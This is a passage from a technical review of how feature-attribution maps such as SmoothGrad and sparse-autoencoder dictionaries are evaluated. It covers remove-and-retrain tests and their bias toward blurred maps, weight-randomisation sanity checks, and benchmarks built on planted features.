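Two remedies make the top features more reproducible without noise. A penalty on the size of the codes favours the single feature in the example, with a total strength of 10 instead of 16.7. In GPT-2, it raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction or in the number of active features. Removing the dominant direction before training, then adding it back to the reconstruction, raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The share for whole dictionaries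 remained between 44% and 68%, so the top features can become much more reproducible without the rest of the dictionary improving. A noise method that stabilised the top features would have to do better than the simple penalty before the improvement could be attributed to the noise.

Delisle and Tan also tested whether more reproducible features gave better control over a model. They left out features partly aligned with the dominant direction, chose five from the top 50 that remained, and used them to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". The intervention had to respond to a change in the subject of the sentence but not to a change in another noun. The success rate rose from 0% to 32% for Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% for GPT-2 and 4% for Qwen-2.5-7B, even though more than three quarters of the top 50 features in each model now recurred across seeds.

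## Whether removal tests can tell faithful maps from blurred ones

A map can be wrong even when training runs agree on it and viewers, such as the students whom Bhusal and colleagues surveyed, approve of it. Removal tests instead delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. Much of the evidence for SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, comes from one such test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). Critics argue that any map whose high-scoring pixels form large patches does well on ROAR.

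### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues train a network and compute a map for every training and test image. In each image they replace the highest-ranked pixels, say half of them, with the dataset's average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map scores, because its top pixels must have held information that the rest of the image could not replace.

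Older removal tests did not retrain the network on the altered images. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on images altered this way reached 63.5%. More than four fifths of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the altered images rather than lost information.

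The full experiment covered ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). It compared 18 ways of ranking pixels at five removal levels, with five training runs each, which comes to 1,350 networks. The noise methods averaged over 15 noisy copies. These are the accuracies after removing the top 90% of pixels, using maps based on the raw gradient:

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
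|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter (ignores the network) | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Raw gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 11.1% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% with VarGrad, compared with 63.5% for random removal. Squaring a single gradient without averaging did only slightly better than random removal, so squaring alone cannot explain the gap.

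Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of retraining, which is that the network being tested is no longer the one the map explains. But their check on artificial data shows why retraining matters. They generated examples with 16 features, of which four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model by least squares. They then tested a ranking they considered completely wrong, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Removing those features quickly damaged the model when it was not retrained, but with retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features, so ROAR correctly showed that the ranking was poor.

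But the original model does use the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features contain a shared random disturbance, and least squares subtracts it by giving the uninformative ones nonzero weights. A faithful map of that model would therefore give them some credit. In this example, ROAR measures which features are informative about the label, and these can differ from the features the original model uses.

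### Why plain SmoothGrad did so badly

Plain SmoothGrad did far worse than random, but the sign of its scores may explain much of this. Pixels are ranked from most positive to most negative, so removing the top 90% leaves the most negative tenth. Pixels with strongly negative gradients also affect the output.

Hooker and colleagues ran a companion test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. On Birdsnap, networks reached 64.6% accuracy when trained on only the highest-ranked tenth of SmoothGrad's pixels, 65.0% on the lowest-ranked tenth, and about 38% on a random tenth. Both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking therefore seem to contain informative pixels, and ranking by absolute value might have done much better in ROAR.

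The winning methods did less well in the companion test. On ImageNet, accuracy was 53.4% with the top tenth of VarGrad's pixels and 63.6% with a random tenth. SmoothGrad-Squared roughly matched random selection, at 63.3%. The two methods' top pixels may lie close together and repeat one another, while random pixels sample the whole scene. That would explain the results, which would be odd if the methods simply found the most informative individual pixels. On the other two datasets, however, both methods beat random selection in this test.

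### Masks that give away the class

The pattern of deleted pixels can carry information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Deleting the pixels that a good map highlights replaces the object with a uniform patch. The retrained network can still classify the image from the patch's position, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

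They measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training networks on the masks alone, with no pixel values. For SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, such a network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. The leak could also explain plain SmoothGrad's poor result, since the retrained networks may have recognised the birds partly from the outlines of the removed areas.

Rong and colleagues designed the remove-and-debias (ROAD) test to hide the mask, and Bhusal and colleagues later used it. ROAD replaces each deleted pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little Gaussian noise so that a network cannot learn to detect the exact averages.

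The new fill made the results more consistent. If a map is good, deleting its top pixels first should do damage, while deleting its bottom pixels first should do little. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the rankings of eight attribution methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so ROAD omits retraining and takes less than 1% of the time that a test with retraining needs.

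ROAD's fill changed which noise method ranked best. For maps based on Integrated Gradients, when the top pixels were deleted first and filled with a fixed colour, VarGrad ranked ahead of SmoothGrad-Squared, and plain SmoothGrad came last. ROAD's fill reversed that order and also put plain SmoothGrad ahead of unsmoothed Integrated Gradients. With Guided Backpropagation, however, SmoothGrad-Squared was still among the best. The ranking of the noise methods therefore depends on how the experimenter fills the deleted pixels, a choice unrelated to the network being explained.

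### Blurring a finished map

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested ROAR with map blurring. A program that blurs a finished map has no access to the network, so the blurred map cannot contain anything about the network that the original did not. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If E is the explainer applied to a given network, A its map and Ã the blurred map, then for any fixed image

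information about E in A ≥ information about E in Ã

The researchers blurred each map with a Gaussian filter one pixel wide and repeated the test on CIFAR-10, on house numbers from street photographs, and on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels and averaged five runs. Blurring generally improved ROAR scores, most clearly on CUB-200, and ROAD scores followed the same pattern. A filter that replaces each score with the highest one in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood also generally helped. Grad-CAM was the main exception, probably because its maps are already so coarse that a light blur hardly changes them.

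The theorem does not by itself show that these improvements are spurious, because processing can make information more usable without adding any. If someone multiplied a good map by −1, multiplying it by −1 again would restore the correct ranking without adding information, and a sound test should reward that. A light Gaussian blur can be undone almost exactly, so it removes very little information. It mainly changes which pixels rank highest.

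A counterexample needs only two pixels. Suppose each pixel is randomly 1 or −1, and the class depends only on the first. One network reads the first pixel. Another was badly trained and reads only the second. Their correct maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now process every map by replacing it with (1, 0), and remove one pixel:

| Network being explained | Accuracy after retraining, correct map | Accuracy after retraining, processed map |
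|---|---|---|
| Reads the first pixel | 50% | 50% |
| Reads the second pixel | 100% | 50% |

Lower scores are better, so the processed map equals the correct map for one network and outperforms it for the other. It scores better because following it always deletes the pixel that determines the label. Yet it contains no information about either network, whereas the correct map shows which network it came from.

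An accurate network can produce the same failure when neighbouring pixels have the same value. In a row of four pixels, let the first two both equal the class, 1 or −1, and let the last two share an unrelated random value. The network predicts the class from the sign of 2x₁ + x₃, which is always correct. Its gradient is (2, 0, 1, 0). Removing the top two pixels, the first and the third, leaves the second, from which a retrained network can still predict the class perfectly. Blurring the gradient over three neighbours gives (⅔, 1, ⅓, ⅓), so the test removes the first two pixels and accuracy drops to 50%. The blurred map scores better even though the network never uses its top-ranked pixel.

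### Random blocks against random pixels

The clearest evidence of this bias comes from an experiment that used no explainer. Song and colleagues ran ROAR on CUB-200 with two kinds of random mask. One deleted pixels scattered over the image, and the other deleted a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one block |
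|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A block covering a tenth of the image did more damage than scattered deletions covering seven tenths of it. Neither mask depends on the image or on any network, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the masks.

A missing pixel can be partly predicted from the neighbours that remain. Rong and colleagues report that directly adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so one neighbour predicts about 79% of a missing pixel's variance. If half of the pixels are removed at random, about 94% of the missing ones still have at least one of their four direct neighbours. If a square block covering half of a 224 by 224 image is removed, only the pixels along the block's edge still have one, about 2.5% of those missing. ROAD's fill has the same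 weakness, since it restores isolated pixels quite well but cannot reliably restore the middle of a large hole.

Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of each method's masks, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for masks made of large patches. For each dataset and removal level, a linear fit to the methods' total variation accounted for more than 80% of the variance in accuracy after retraining, even without added blur. This does not prove that smoothness causes the good scores, since a method that found the object correctly would also produce patches.

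### What happens to the case for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted more scattered pixels. They did not explain why this happened or why it helped. Song and colleagues' results may explain the high scores. They also show that the random baseline was too easy to beat, because it used scattered pixels while the winning methods produced patches.

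The shape of the removed region may affect accuracy enough to matter. Removing half of the pixels in Birdsnap images according to SmoothGrad-Squared reduced accuracy to 33.0%, 18 percentage points lower than random removal did. On CUB-200, removing a random block instead of random pixels lowered accuracy by 43 points. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, although both contain bird photographs and both studies used a ResNet-50.

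When few pixels are removed, the shape of the removed region seems less able to explain the results on its own. Deleting the top 10% of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared lowered the accuracy of Birdsnap networks by 17 points more than random deletion did, whereas deleting a random block of that size lowered the accuracy of CUB-200 networks by 10 points more than deleting scattered pixels did. SmoothGrad-Squared may therefore place its patches better than chance. This is a modest achievement, because a fixed patch in the middle of every photograph would probably also beat a random block. The blurriness bias weakens the ROAR evidence for the two methods, but nobody has shown that the bias accounts for all of that evidence.

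A direct control could settle how much the noise contributes. An experimenter would square the raw gradient to remove its sign, then blur it until its masks have the same total variation as those of SmoothGrad-Squared at each removal level. If both maps then got the same ROAR score, the noisy copies would have contributed nothing that the test can detect beyond smoothness. If SmoothGrad-Squared still scored better, averaging over noisy inputs would be finding informative regions that blurring misses. Even a clearly better score would not show that the original network uses those regions, because ROAR retrains the network and the regions might only be informative about the label. Song and colleagues' experiments do not provide this control, because they applied the same light blur to every map instead of matching the maps for smoothness.

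Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR and ROAD scores, so that readers can see how much of a method's lead its smoothness could explain. Their experiments covered only images, and they expect the bias to take other forms in other kinds of data.

### Shifting the image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to deletion itself in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel, by 2 in another, and hardly at all in a third. One map scores the pixels (1, 2, 0), in line with the real differences, and another scores them (2, 1, 0). A retrained network can tell the images apart until both of the first two pixels are removed, so ROAR gives the maps the same score.

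Park and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the map from the image, which changes every pixel in proportion to its score. This could leave a visible trace of the map that a retrained network could use, so they add a little noise and clean the result with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. They report that the resulting rankings agree well with known answers in simple cases.

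The cleaning step may bring back a preference for smooth maps. Subtracting a grainy map changes an image much as noise would, and Park and colleagues treat the map as noise when they set the cleaning strength. A diffusion model would probably erase much of a grainy change and leave more of a smooth one. Testing GOAR with blurred maps would show whether this happens.

### Map blurring against SmoothGrad on localisation

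The nearest existing comparison between blurring and injected noise measures where a map's scores fall and does not test removal. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid. For each class, they calculated the share of the map's positive scores that fell on the photograph of that class. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

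They blurred finished maps from Integrated Gradients and from the gradient multiplied by the input, using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels on images 448 pixels wide. For SmoothGrad, they averaged the same two kinds of map over 15 noisy copies, tried noise levels from 1% to 30% and kept the best. Blurring localised clearly better than SmoothGrad in three of the four cases: both kinds of map on VGG11, and Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18. SmoothGrad might have done somewhat better with more copies, since the random error with 15 is nearly twice as large as with the 50 that Smilkov and colleagues found sufficient.

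The exception was the gradient multiplied by the input on ResNet-18, where blurring did not help. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) found the same split between larger networks of the two families, but did not repeat the comparison with SmoothGrad on those networks. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's localisation scores and those of Grad-CAM, which localises well on these grids. A high value means the two methods succeed and fail on the same images.

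| Network | Integrated Gradients, unblurred | Blurred | Gradient times input, unblurred | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Rao and colleagues trace the difference to batch normalisation layers, which recentre and rescale the activations. The ResNets have these layers, but the standard VGG networks do not. Recentring makes the signs of individual contributions nearly random and moves some of the information into the layers' constant terms, which the gradient multiplied by the input leaves out. Blurring also failed to help when the researchers tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation.

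Blurring can legitimately improve localisation by letting positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the scores are 3, −1, 3 and −1 on the correct photograph and 2, −2, 2 and −2 on another. The correct photograph has 60% of the positive score (6 of 10). Averaging within each photograph gives 1 everywhere on the correct one and 0 everywhere on the other, so the correct photograph's share rises to 100%. In a ReLU network, the gradient multiplied by the input, summed over all pixels, equals the output apart from constant terms. Its average over a region therefore approximates that region's net contribution, so a blurred map can describe regions reasonably well even if it is wrong about single pixels.

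Good localisation does not prove faithfulness. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the photograph of one breed affected the network's score for the other, so a faithful map would have highlighted both photographs and received a lower localisation score. Rao and colleagues also rebuilt the networks so that only one photograph could affect each output. For these networks, the unblurred maps were almost perfect, and blurring made them slightly worse by spreading credit across the borders between photographs.

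## Whether tests with known answers can settle the question

Rao and colleagues could recognise errors in the maps of their rebuilt networks because they knew which photograph affected each output. Other researchers have created known answers by erasing what a network learned or writing its weights by hand.

### Randomising the weights

A map that describes what a network learned should change when the learned weights are erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested this on Inception v3 by replacing the weights with random values, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers, and comparing the new maps with the originals at each stage. Guided Backpropagation failed, while the raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Mucsányi and colleagues also count SmoothGrad as passing, but note that its map ended up as a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

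Outlines can appear in the gradient map of an untrained network because of how convolution works. Suppose a network slides one random 3-by-3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are on. Within a uniform area, the same units are on everywhere, so every pixel gets the same derivative. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the derivative. The outlines therefore describe the random network correctly.

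In another test, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, while Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The result of a test can depend on how the researcher compares the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost immediately. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also points out that some numerical measures distinguished between maps that looked alike.

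SmoothGrad passes the test because its output changes when the network's weights change, which shows that it depends on the network. A blurred copy of the raw gradient would also change with the weights, so the result does not show that averaging over noise helps.

### Why the biggest change is not the best result

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A common measure of change is structural similarity, which contains the factor

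(2·cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

for matching patches of the maps A and B, where C is a small constant. If both maps consist of independent random numbers, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get an excellent score.

Comparing maps from a trained network and a randomised one penalises averaging. Suppose each pixel's score has a part that stays the same when the weights are randomised, with variance 1, and an erratic part with variance 9 that is unrelated in the two networks. The maps then have a correlation of 0.1. If averaging over 50 noisy copies divides the erratic variance by 50, the correlation rises to 0.85. The averaged map looks much less sensitive to the weights, although the part that survives randomisation hasn't changed.

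A faithful map may also stay similar after weights are randomised. Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, and the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If the activations in one group are ten times larger than those in another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one.

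In an occlusion test that blurred the highest-scoring patches, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the raw gradient. Binder and colleagues conclude that weight randomisation should serve only as a yes-or-no test of whether the map depends on the weights.

Test results also depend on the choice of task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A correct map should highlight a different object for each network, and both the raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this test. On photographs with a single central object, two networks may have similar maps because there is little else for either to respond to.

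### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built pairs of networks that do exactly the same thing. They added a constant m to every input and changed the bias of each first-layer unit to cancel it:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Everything after this step is identical, including the output and the input gradient, so they argue that the two networks should also have identical maps. In their experiment, one network took handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same digits with values from −1 to 0.

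The raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, but the gradient multiplied by the input failed. For example, 2x at x = 0.5 and 2x + 2 at x = −0.5 both equal 1, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients passed with a black image as the reference and failed with zero. The failure with zero is partly a matter of definition, because zero means black in one network and white in the other, so one map compares the input with black and the other compares it with white.

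SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged. It has to pass when that method does, because every noisy copy in one network has a matching copy in the other with the same map. Kindermans and colleagues write that SmoothGrad always inherits the sensitivity of the method it averages, but averaging can change the size of a failure. For the gradient multiplied by the input, the two maps differ by m times the gradient at each pixel. Averaging replaces that gradient with the SmoothGrad value, which may be much smaller if the gradient keeps changing sign.

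A constant map passes this test as well, so it complements weight randomisation and cannot replace it.

### Networks built by hand

Researchers can get a more complete answer key by drawing images whose labels depend on known pixels and training a network on them, but the network may learn a shortcut. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to classify two images correctly, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. When they separated the objects, the network still classified every edge object correctly but only half of the central ones. A map that highlighted the central object would have matched the researchers' design but been wrong about the network.

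They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network takes an image with patches of four colours and outputs the colour that covers the most pixels. Every pixel of the winning colour counts equally for that answer, every pixel of another patch colour counts equally against it, and the background has no effect. They scored each map on how much of it fell on relevant pixels and how much of the relevant area it covered, combined these into an F₁ score, and required at least 0.5 to pass.

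The results depended heavily on the settings. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the reference was the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when it was black. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed for positive contributions, but only after Zhang and colleagues smoothed the answer key to allow for its coarse maps, so that comparison cannot show whether smoothing an explanation makes it less accurate.

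They also used the known answers to check removal tests. In one version of the network, unfamiliar colours produced unpredictable outputs, as unfamiliar images can in a trained network. A test that inserts pixels in order of importance then ranked eight methods, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.02 with the true ranking, compared with 0.42 without the unpredictable outputs. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the true rankings used different answer keys, one for positive contributions and one for all contributions.

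Zhang and colleagues describe SmoothGrad but did not test it, though its result can be predicted from the weights. Each colour detector outputs 1 for its exact colour and falls to 0 once the red, green and blue values have moved by a total of one step out of 255, beyond which its gradient is zero. Noise of 15% moves each value by about 38 steps, so a noisy pixel stays close enough to have a nonzero gradient only about 1.5 times in a million. A SmoothGrad map from 50 copies would therefore be almost entirely blank, and SmoothGrad would fail.

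That failure would say little about photographs, which people can still recognise under 15% noise. It would show that SmoothGrad can miss every relevant pixel when a network relies on exact values. A fairer test would plant features of different widths. Take

f = x₁ + 0.1·sin(50x₂)

and suppose that the two pixels are far apart. At zero, the raw gradient is (1, 5). A step of 0.001 in x₂ does move the output five times as far as the same step in x₁. But a step of 1 in x₁ moves the output by 1, while no step in x₂ from zero can move it by more than 0.1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives almost exactly (1, 0), the better guide to large steps. Blurring the raw gradient leaves most of the score around x₂. In this case averaging over noisy inputs achieves something that map blurring cannot.

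### Dictionaries with planted features

Nobody knows the complete list of features in a language model, so researchers test SAEs on artificial activations with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some tend to occur together, and others occur only when a more general feature is active, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 features because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to represent every real feature.

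Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of dictionary, all without injected noise, and none recovered the planted features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs best detected when the planted features were active, with an F₁ score of about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Supervised probes for the most common features reached 0.97. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but learned poor features. When the planted features were packed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed better and recovered less.

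Explained variance fell sharply in Baker and Li's noisy dictionaries. Reconstruction and recovery can move in opposite directions, so the drop does not prove that noise led to worse features. Only a planted test could show that, and Baker and Li did not run one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

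They then trained dictionaries on real language models with some parts fixed at random values. These are the results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features. Causal editing measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
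| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Detectors fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Full training was significantly better than the restricted dictionaries in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in saying that the two match. The second row is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any chosen feature, while two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of 0.02. The dictionaries with fully fixed parts are the better baseline, and their probing scores are close enough to those of trained ones to make probing weak evidence of real features.

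### From built networks to trained ones

A method that fails on a built network does not work for every network. A method that succeeds there may still fail on trained networks, because they may compute in ways that nobody thought to plant. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because a dictionary that fails when the features really are fixed directions is unlikely to work in a language model. They also found several patterns already known from language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs learning good features but reconstructing poorly. This supports using the benchmark to compare designs, but its number of features and the strength of their correlations are guesses.

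The top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the planted features when all were equally common, yet on Gemma-2-2B its partly frozen versions stayed competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that it succeeded in the first test only because the data were simple. The results could equally mean that the benchmarks for real models cannot detect when an SAE has recovered the features, as the rest of their paper suggests.

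Trained networks with partly known answers are a useful middle ground. Examples include the pair trained on digits and shapes, and Rao and colleagues' rebuilt classifiers. For language, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic transformers with known circuits, although it tests circuit discovery, not dictionaries.

### A test procedure

No single test separates a faithful explanation from a smooth one, but a sequence of them could.

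| Step | What the result would mean |
|---|---|
| Name the function being explained and the size of change the explanation should predict | An explanation that predicts only the smoothed function describes a surrogate. If nobody states a size, a good score at one size may hide failure at another. |
| Sweep σ, starting from zero | If predictions improve up to some noise level, averaging may be removing distractions. If only stability improves, the noise may be removing information. |
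| Compare with an equally smooth or stable explanation made without noise | A tie means that the noise added nothing the test can detect. |
| Randomise the network's weights | An explanation that stays the same although the output changes is unusable. A larger change is not a better result. |
| Check planted features | A miss identifies a kind of computation that the method gets wrong. Success shows that the method can work under the planted conditions. |
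| Predict the effects of new interventions | Better predictions than the noise-free control are direct evidence of faithfulness, for changes of that kind and size. |

Researchers should fix the last set of predictions in advance. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve differential equations, did this by writing the predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code and storing a timestamped fingerprint of the code before training any of the networks reserved for the test.

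### The procedure applied to SmoothGrad

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much a ResNet-50's class score for a photograph, with no noise added, changes when a 16-by-16-pixel patch is replaced with a blurred copy. The auditor computes signed SmoothGrad maps at noise levels from 0% to 30%. To predict the change from a map, the auditor multiplies the map's score for each pixel value in the patch by the change in that value, then adds up the results. Each map averages over enough noisy copies of the photograph that two independent maps give nearly the same predictions.

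The interventions should not be Gaussian noise with the same σ that SmoothGrad uses. SmoothGrad is by construction the best linear predictor of the network's response to that noise, so it would score highest regardless of what the network computed.

As a control, the auditor blurs the raw gradient until it is as smooth as the SmoothGrad map at each noise level σ. Both maps should change when the auditor randomizes the weights. The auditor then uses the planted function, which has a trend in one pixel and a ripple in another, to check that σ selects the right scale and that the blurred map fails where it should.

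Finally, the auditor picks new photographs and patches and tests both the full replacement and a step 1% of the way towards it. If SmoothGrad predicts the effect of the full replacement better than both the raw gradient and the blurred map, averaging has made the explanation more faithful for changes of that size. SmoothGrad could still be less accurate than the raw gradient on the small step, which would confirm that smoothing hides real local behaviour. If the blurred map predicts the effect of the full replacement as well as SmoothGrad does, the benefit comes from smoothness. If the raw gradient is the most accurate at both sizes, the noise has discarded information that mattered.

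### The procedure applied to a noisy dictionary

For dictionaries, the most promising version of the test adds noise to the codes after features are selected, which avoids the scrambled selections that Baker and Li found. A researcher would train dictionaries at several noise levels, including zero, each with independent starting weights. The researcher would then use them to explain one layer of an unchanged language model and predict the effect of removing a single feature. Baker and Li used 13 seeds per setting, the fewest with which their test could reach five standard deviations.

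The control is a noise-free dictionary with the same numbers of working and active features, and a penalty tuned to give the same cross-seed stability. *PhysSAE* also matches two random dictionaries of the same size to show how much agreement would occur by chance. For the randomisation step, the researcher trains further dictionaries on a copy of the language model with random weights. If their features get descriptions as good as those for the trained model's features, the descriptions are not evidence of anything the model learned.

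On planted data, the researcher should report recovery separately for common and rare features. Suppose noise raises the share of features that recur across seeds from 40% to 60%. If recovery of rare planted features also rises, the noise has helped the dictionary find them, but if their recovery falls from 10% to 2%, the dictionary has become more stable by leaving them out. Finally, the researcher should use each dictionary to predict how removing chosen features will change the model's next-word probabilities on new text, and check whether the noisy dictionary gives better predictions than the control.

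Published studies have completed only parts of this sequence:

| Step | SmoothGrad | Baker and Li's noisy dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Function and size of change | Done by Yeh and colleagues | Function named, but no intervention to predict |
| Sweep of σ | Done by eye, and for closeness to the raw gradient | Done for reconstruction and for overlap between passes |
| Equally smooth or stable control | Not done; Rao and colleagues compared localisation with a single blur width | Not done with sampling on |
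| Random weights | Done | Not done |
| Planted features | Done for linear models, and partly with digits on random backgrounds | Not done |
| New interventions | Done for removed patches, without a blurred control | Not done with sampling on |
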